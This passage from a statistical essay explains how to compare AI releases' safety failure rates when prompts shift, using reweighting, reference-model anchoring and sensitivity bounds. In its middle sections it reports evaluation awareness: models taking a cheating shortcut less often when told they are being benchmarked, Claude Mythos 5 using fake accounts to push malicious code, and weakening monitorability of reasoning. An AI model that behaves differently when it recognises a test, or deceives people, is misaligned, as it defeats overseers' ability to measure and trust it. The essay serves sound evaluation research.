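The newer model fails much less often than the older one on both sets of prompts. Yet the share of conversations that go wrong rises from 1.9% to 2.7%, because people now ask for riskier things. A perfectly weighted comparison would estimate the older model's failure rate on the new prompts, 4.6%, and compare it with the newer model's 2.7%. That correctly shows which model handles the new prompts better, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the release had reduced failures among users.

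An experiment could measure all four numbers by randomly assigning users to the two models, saving what each group wrote, and running both models on both sets of prompts. Without such an experiment, changes in the prompts could have many causes. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, changes in privacy settings that affect which conversations the developer may use, and the time of year. The variation they found within single deployments is consistent with gradual change but doesn't prove it. For the failure types whose rates changed most, the changes were larger between deployments than within them.

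Users' adaptation to a release also causes hidden bias within a type of prompt. Ordinary users of release A had learned which requests it handled badly, and had reworded them or given up on them. Release A therefore did better on their prompts than it would on prompts written for release B, so its weighted failure rate is too low and the comparison is biased against release B. Attackers probably bias the comparison in favor of release B, because the old attacks were tuned to release A.

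The useful records here are easy to keep: the date of each prompt, the model the user was using at the time, and how long they had been using it. Traffic from the first weeks after a launch should have a separate label, because people have not yet settled into new habits. If the developer moves users to the new model in stages, it should log when each user moved and whether they chose to, since enthusiasts who switch early are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

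### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test will give misleading results even if the prompts cover the right topics in the right proportions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests of alignment.

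Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure how recognizable tests are. They collected its transcripts from ordinary ChatGPT use and from established public and private tests on subjects from competition mathematics to deception. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then either judged whether each transcript came from a test or checked the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness of being tested.

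| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Established tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning considers how people oversee or grade the model | 0.12% | 62% to 76% (alignment tests) |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called `solution.py`. Its errors on real conversations often involved people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations built from real prompts were far harder to tell apart from real ones, with rates within 2.6 times those of actual use on all three measures.

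The detector had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer, so a rate near 100% shows only that the transcript contains the clues. The lower figures for the model's own reasoning better indicate how often the model brought up the subject unprompted, but they do not show that it behaved differently as a result.

The detector's figures show a serious lack of overlap between tests and real use. Suppose an evaluator weighted 1,000 old test prompts to match production traffic and included "looks like a test" as a covariate. At the most favorable end of the range, about 11 of the old prompts would look real, and they would have to carry nearly 95% of the weight, for an effective sample size of about 12. At the other end, none would look real, so there would be no prompts to weight up. Leaving the covariate out would produce less extreme weights, but they would hide the lack of overlap.

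Tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Evaluators therefore need to record what a model thought the test was about, as well as whether it mentioned a test.

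### Awareness that differs between releases

If both releases changed their behavior equally in tests, the effect would cancel when an evaluator subtracted one score from the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the failure rates of releases A and B in real use, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the amounts by which being in a recognizable test changes them. The difference between the test scores is

$$(a + e_A) - (b + e_B) = (a - b) + (e_A - e_B).$$

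The comparison is biased when a test setting changes the two models' failure rates by different amounts. Suppose the true failure rates are 6.0% for release A and 5.0% for release B, and the test setting lowers them by 0.5 and 3.0 points. The measured rates would be 5.5% and 2.0%, so a real improvement of 1 point would appear to be 3.5 points. Running both models on identical prompts does not remove this bias, because the models react differently to the same test.

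Differences of this kind may already be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested two consecutive Claude releases on a task with a tempting shortcut that amounts to cheating. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 53% and 7%. The added sentence doubled the gap between the releases from 23 to 46 percentage points. The post describes its work as very tentative and uses this sentence because it seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

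Anthropic's own figures suggest that evaluation awareness is rising. In an audit, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which quotes these numbers, criticizes the system card for giving almost no information about whether the affected choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. The criticism is fair because the bias depends on $e_A$ and $e_B$, which a count of affected transcripts doesn't provide.

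Stated awareness can also fall from one release to the next. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A drop like this could mean that the newer model suspects tests less often, or only that it mentions its suspicions less often.

AISI's recent findings make the more innocent reading harder to rely on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests of leading models that many of the properties that allow people to monitor a model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Monitors typically read both an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If that reasoning becomes less informative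 with each release, so will a comparison of how often two models mention a test.

Even experts with full access can disagree about the cause of an improvement. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agree that it was the most aggressive model tested and that newer Claude models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Reweighting the test scenarios can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same scores on each scenario.

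Evaluators therefore need evidence about the particular pair of releases to determine the direction of the bias. If release B behaves better when it recognizes a test and release A behaves the same either way, B's improvement will look too large. If B more often misreads what a test is for, as some of the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did, B may look worse than it is in use. An evaluator who wants to check the direction later should keep the complete test environment, including file names and any text that describes the task, along with each model's reasoning where the developer can provide it. The evaluator should also label the old and new transcripts together with one fixed detector, so that a change in the detector isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

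## Testing for hidden differences and bounding their effect

Nobody can run release A on the new prompts, but the evaluator can run a third model, called a reference model, on both the old and the new prompts. The evaluator can then weight the reference model's old results to estimate its failure rate on the new prompts, measure that rate directly, and check whether the two agree.

### Running a reference model on both sets

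The weights depend only on the prompts, so release A's weights also apply to the reference model. In the invented example, the evaluator runs the reference model on all 1,000 old prompts, applies the four weights (1, 4, 0.25 and 1), and gets a failure rate of 6.5%. On the 1,000 new prompts, the same model fails 4.5% of the time. If the weights accounted for every difference that matters to this model, the two rates would agree apart from chance. Even after weighting, the old prompts are about 2 points harder for it, for a reason the covariates don't record.

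The test requires only 2,000 scored responses, but both runs must use exactly the same version of the reference model, the same settings and the same judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's two Auto-review scores don't meet that standard because they may come from different versions of the model.

Chance also affects the 2-point gap. If the reference model's results vary about as much as release A's, the gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Sampling several responses to each prompt would reduce the standard error somewhat.

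A match between the two rates would be reassuring but would not prove that release A's estimate is right, because the same hidden feature can affect models differently. Suppose skilled authors' prompts work well on release A but no better than anyone else's on the reference model. The reference model would then have the same failure rate on both sets, while release A's weighted rate would still be 2 points too high. The rates would also match for a model that almost never fails, even if the sets differed in ways that mattered for release A. The best reference model is probably an older release from the same developer, with failure rates close to release A's on each type of prompt.

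A mismatch can also mislead. If the old prompts are public, a recent reference model may have seen them in training and learned to refuse them. The old prompts would then look too easy for reasons unrelated to release A.

### Using the reference model as an anchor

The evaluator can also use the reference model to correct the comparison between releases A and B. This means comparing each release with the reference model on the prompts that both answered, instead of comparing the releases directly.

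| Failure rate (invented data) | Weighted old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Release A | 6.0% | unknown |
| Reference model | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Release B | not tested | 5.0% |

Release A is 0.5 points below the reference model, and release B is 0.5 points above it. The anchored difference is

$$(5.0 - 4.5) - (6.0 - 6.5) = 1.0 ,$$

so release B is 1.0 point worse than release A. Weighting alone made it look 1.0 point better. The anchored estimate of release A's rate on the new prompts is 4.0%, which is the true rate in the version of the example with unrecorded skilled authors. The correction is exact there because skilled authorship adds the same 5 points, on average, to both models' failure rates.

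Let $Y_A$ and $Y_R$ be 1 if release A and the reference model fail on a prompt, and 0 otherwise. The anchored comparison assumes that

$$E_{\text{old}}[Y_A - Y_R \mid X = x] = E_{\text{new}}[Y_A - Y_R \mid X = x]$$

for every combination $x$ of the balanced covariates. In words, the gap between release A and the reference model carries over from the old prompts to the new ones. As with carrying a trial's results to a new population, this is weaker than assuming that release A's own failure rate carries over, because effects that both models share cancel out.

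If a hidden feature adds $d_A$ points to release A's failure rate and $d_R$ points to the reference model's, the remaining error is $(d_A - d_R)$ times the difference in how common the feature is. In the example, where the share of skilled authors drops by 40 points, release B would still be worse than release A unless skilled authorship added less than 2.5 points to release A's failure rate, which is half its effect on the reference model.

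An anchor doesn't help if the developer kept old prompts because release A failed on them. Release A's recorded rate is then inflated by chance failures that the reference model doesn't share. An anchored comparison is also noisier, because it combines four measured rates instead of two. If the models fail independently, the standard error rises from 1.2 to about 1.7 points, so the example doesn't establish that either release is safer. When models tend to fail on the same prompts, some of this noise cancels.

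Release B can be the reference model if the evaluator can run it on the old prompts. The calculation then reduces to the weighted gap between releases A and B on those prompts. A separate reference model is useful when an outside evaluator can't run release B, or when release B was trained on the old test.

Several reference models are better than one. Suppose five available models all do 0.9 to 2.3 points better on the new prompts than their weighted old results predict. If release A resembles them, its rate on the new prompts is between 3.7% and 5.1%. Release B's rate of 5.0% is near the top of that range, so B is probably no improvement on A, though sampling error widens the range.

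### Anchored comparisons in medicine

Drug companies face much the same problem. A company and its competitor may have each tested their own drug against a placebo, in different patients, when no trial has compared the two drugs directly. The company has its own patients' records but only published averages for the competitor's trial. In a matching-adjusted indirect comparison, it weights its own patients to match those averages, then compares the two drugs' advantages over placebo. The placebo corresponds to the reference model. Chen and colleagues point out that this method is equivalent to entropy balancing, because its usual weights solve the same equations.

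Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 18*, advise on these comparisons for submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service. Their advice is not formal NICE policy. They distinguish anchored comparisons, which use a shared treatment such as a placebo, from unanchored ones, which compare the two drugs' outcomes directly after weighting. An unanchored comparison has to account for everything that predicts the outcome and differs between the trials, a condition they describe as "largely considered impossible to meet". They recommend an anchored comparison whenever a shared treatment exists.

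The comparison between release A's weighted 6.0% and release B's 5.0% is unanchored, so the same warning applies. Phillippo and colleagues say that anyone presenting an unanchored comparison should either estimate the remaining error or state that it is probably substantial and could be larger than the effect.

Unanchored comparisons have nonetheless been common. *Population adjustment methods for indirect comparisons*, a review of NICE appraisals published between 2010 and April 2018, found that 18 of 268 used population adjustment and that 16 of those 18 were unanchored. Most of that period came before the 2016 advice. Nearly all the cases concerned cancer drugs, which regulators often approve based on trials with no comparison group. Evaluators of language models have less reason to use unanchored comparisons, because running another model is far easier than adding a placebo group to a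 finished trial.

In their medical guidance, Phillippo and colleagues also advise leaving out of the weights any covariate that doesn't change the size of a difference. Such covariates don't matter for carrying the difference over, and including them loses precision. If extra turns added the same number of percentage points to release A's failure rate as to the reference model's, the evaluator could drop the multi-turn target, which would raise the effective sample size from 471 to 735.

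Phillippo and colleagues warn that the result also depends on the scale, because a gap that stays constant in percentage points won't generally stay constant in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. In the running example, the scale makes little difference, since carrying over the gap in log-odds gives release A a rate of 4.1% instead of 4.0%. But suppose another old model fails on 12% of the weighted old prompts, and its reference model fails on 20% of them and 10% of the new ones. Carrying over the 8-point gap gives the old model a rate of 2% on the new prompts, while carrying over the gap in log-odds gives 5.7%. A new model that failed on 5% of the new prompts would then look worse than the old model if the gap were carried over in percentage points, but better if it were carried over in log-odds.

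Medical researchers usually prefer log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes because treatment effects tend to vary less between trials on that scale. Nobody seems to have checked whether this also holds for gaps between language models, so evaluators should report results on both scales and treat a disagreement as a sign that the result is fragile.

Even careful anchored comparisons can appear to contradict each other. Novartis and AbbVie each compared their drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, using the same two placebo-controlled trials. One analysis found Novartis's drug significantly more effective, while the other found the two about equally effective and AbbVie's better value. Each company had weighted the patients in its own trial to resemble those in its competitor's, so the two analyses applied to different populations. Two AI developers could reach apparently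 conflicting results for the same reason if each reweighted its own tests to match the other's.

### The omitted-variable bound

Sometimes no suitable reference model exists, or the evaluator wants to know how strong a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a general formula for the error caused by leaving out a variable, and Lin and colleagues adapt it to language models tested on a new kind of text. For release A's weighted failure rate, the bound is

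$$|\text{bias}| \le |\rho|\; C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu .$$

The evaluator can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the records but has to make assumptions about the other three terms:

- $\sigma$ measures how unpredictable failures remain once the covariates are known. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each result (1 or 0) and the failure rate for that type of prompt. In the example, it is 0.255.
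- $\nu$ measures how uneven the weights are. It is the square root of the average squared weight described earlier, which here is $\sqrt{2.125}$, or 1.46.
- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in release A's failures that the hidden characteristics would explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportional increase in the average squared weight if the weights also corrected for the hidden characteristics.
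- $\rho$ is a correlation across the old prompts. Adding the hidden characteristics would change each prompt's predicted failure rate and its weight, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those two changes.

Multiplying $\sigma$ by $\nu$ gives 0.371, so the bound is about 37 percentage points times the product of the three strength parameters. If that product is 0.027, hidden differences could erase release B's 1-point gain.

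In the version with skilled authors, authorship explains 3.0% of the remaining variation in release A's failures, so $C_Y$ is 0.17. Correcting for authorship would raise the average squared weight by 64%, so $C_D$ is 0.8. The correlation is −0.39, which is negative because the prompts with higher failure rates lose weight. Ignoring the sign, the product of the three is 0.054, and multiplying it by 37.1 points gives the actual bias of 2.0 points. The formula is exact here because it uses the true values, and it becomes a bound when the evaluator uses the largest values that seem plausible.

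In the bound, $\rho$ should be an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1, as Chernozhukov and colleagues define it. Lin and colleagues use the same formula but describe $\rho$ as a squared correlation, which appears to be a mistake. In the example, squaring the correlation would reduce the bound to 0.8 points, well below the real bias of 2.0.

Adding a covariate can tighten or loosen the bound. It lowers $\sigma$ if the covariate predicts failure, but raises $\nu$ if the covariate differs greatly between the two sets. The bound can also be larger than any possible error. For example, a failure rate of 6.0% can't be too high by more than 6.0 points. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest capping the bound at such limits.

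They also propose a one-number summary, the robustness value. This is the smallest share of variation that hidden characteristics would have to explain to change the conclusion, assuming the worst possible correlation and the same share of both the remaining variation in failures and the variation in the corrected weights. For the 1-point gain it is about 2.7%. After allowing for sampling error it is zero, because the confidence interval for the gain already includes no difference.

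### Calibrating the bound with known covariates

Few people have an intuition for whether 0.027 is large or small. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden characteristics with ones the evaluator recorded. The evaluator leaves out one recorded covariate, repeats the calculation, and sees how much $\sigma$, $\nu$ and the estimate change.

Write $\sigma_{-j}$ and $\nu_{-j}$ for the values without covariate $j$. A hidden characteristic $k$ times as strong as that covariate would have

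$$C_Y^2 = k\left(\frac{\sigma_{-j}^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right), \qquad C_D^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = k\left(\frac{\nu^2}{\nu_{-j}^2} - 1\right).$$

If the evaluator leaves out the number of turns, $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.0648 to 0.0681 and $\nu^2$ falls from 2.125 to 1.36. With $k = 1$, these changes give $C_Y^2 = 0.050$ and $C_D^2 = 1.29$. The change in the estimate, from 6.00% to 4.08%, implies a correlation of 0.38. The table shows the same calculation for jailbreak status.

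| Covariate left out (invented data) | $C_Y^2$ | $C_D^2$ | Size of $\rho$ | Bias if the hidden factor is equally strong | Bias if it is a quarter as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.050 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 3.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Jailbreak status | 0.077 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |

A hidden characteristic a quarter as strong as jailbreak status could more than erase the 1-point gain. A hidden characteristic a quarter as strong as the number of turns could do so only with a correlation above about 0.6. The gain is therefore fragile. These benchmarks are also uncertain because they are based on 78 failures.

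Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to a study of whether access to a 401(k), an American workplace pension, increases people's savings. The adjusted estimate was an increase of about $9,000. Hidden differences between employers could have overturned this estimate if they mattered as much as workers' income, but not if they mattered only a quarter as much. They argue that no hidden feature of an employer is likely to matter as much as income. An evaluator would find it harder to argue that a tester's skill matters much less than the type of prompt.

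The pension study also reports results with the correlation limited to 0.5, because none of its known covariates had a higher one. That limit isn't safe in general, since jailbreak status in the invented example has a correlation of 0.99.

An evaluator can also calibrate the bound with the reference model, using a method Lin and colleagues applied to GPT-4.1. They had its true scores on the altered mathematics problems, and they increased the assumed strength of the hidden variables until the bound reached the true score. If the reference model's $\sigma$ is similar to release A's, the 2.0-point error implies a product of about 0.054, twice the value that would erase the gain. $C_D$ depends only on the prompts, so it is the same for both models, but $C_Y$ and $\rho$ may differ.

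In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training worked best when this product was about 0.06 for hate speech and 0.8 for the sentence ratings. The best values for training don't directly measure bias in a safety test, but even 0.06 would allow for an error of 2.2 points in the example.

### Limiting how far each weight can change

In the marginal sensitivity model, another common approach, the evaluator picks a number $\Lambda$ of at least 1 and assumes that correcting for all hidden differences would multiply or divide any prompt's weight by at most $\Lambda$. The evaluator then finds the highest and lowest failure rates that such changes allow.

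In the invented example, the corrected weights must still give each type of prompt its share of the target. Release A's estimate is therefore lowest when every failed prompt has its weight divided by $\Lambda$ and the passed prompts of the same type make up the difference. For small values of $\Lambda$, the possible range is

$$\frac{6.0\%}{\Lambda} \quad\text{to}\quad 6.0\% \times \Lambda .$$

If hidden factors change the weights by a factor of $\Lambda = 1.2$, the range is 5.0% to 7.2%, so they could erase release B's gain.

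A limit on each weight is easy to explain, but the resulting bound is for the worst case the limit allows. Accounting for skilled authorship divides some weights by 5, so $\Lambda$ has to be 5. The bound then runs from 1.2% to about 24%, although the actual error is only 2 percentage points.

Chernozhukov and colleagues criticize the method for limiting the worst case when a limit on the average would be enough. In one of their examples, a normally distributed hidden factor weakly affects who receives a treatment. Because a normal distribution has no largest value, a few people can have extreme weights and no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough. Yet the factor accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in the corrected weights. They suggest using $\Lambda$ as a rough guide to the earlier bound instead, since $C_D^2$ is at most $(\Lambda-1)^2/\Lambda$. For most safety comparisons, the omitted-variable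 bound seems the better choice.

### The tipping point

A single suspected cause needs much less mathematics. If skilled authorship adds 5 points to release A's failure rate, and the share of skilled authors among otherwise similar prompts is 20 points higher in the old set, the weighted rate is too high by

$$5 \times 0.20 = 1.0 \text{ point},$$

which is release B's entire gain. The difference between the two sets that erases the gain is the tipping point, and it depends on the size of the effect:

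| Effect of skilled authorship on release A's failure rate (invented data) | Difference in skilled authorship that erases the 1-point gain |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 50 points |
| 5 points | 20 points |
| 10 points | 10 points |

An evaluator without a record of who wrote each prompt may still know something about the teams. If experts wrote about half of the old prompts and at least 40% of the new ones, a 5-point effect could explain at most half of the gain. If the developer replaced a specialist team with general contractors, a 20-point difference in the share of prompts written by experts is easy to believe.

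The tipping point is probably the most useful of these calculations for readers of a system card, because they can judge it without knowing statistics. It covers only a cause that someone has already thought of, so it works best alongside a reference-model test, which can detect unsuspected causes.

### What to report

Phillippo and colleagues found that 9 of 11 published medical applications gave little evidence that adjustment would make the comparison more accurate. They set out what such analyses should report, and most of it carries over to AI safety tests. A report of an adjusted comparison should disclose:

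1. The target population, including the product and dates if it represents real traffic, and why it suits the decision.
2. The exact model versions, system prompts, tools, number of attempts and judge for each set of results, with any differences that remain.
3. How each prompt entered the old set, including whether anyone chose or deleted prompts because of how a model had answered.
4. Every balanced covariate, the evidence that it affects failure, when the evaluator chose it, and its average in the old set before and after weighting and in the new set.
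5. The spread of the weights, the effective sample size, and any kinds of new prompt that the old set lacks.
6. The raw, weighted and anchored differences side by side, with confidence intervals. In the example, release B is 2.8 points better, 1.0 point better and 1.0 point worse.
7. The results of every reference model the evaluator ran, including those that weaken the conclusion, and whether the anchored comparison uses percentage points or log-odds.
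8. The tipping point for the most likely hidden cause, and the omitted-variable bound with its assumed values and the known covariates used to judge them.
9. The code and prompt-by-prompt results, or a table of failures by prompt type if the prompts are too dangerous to publish.
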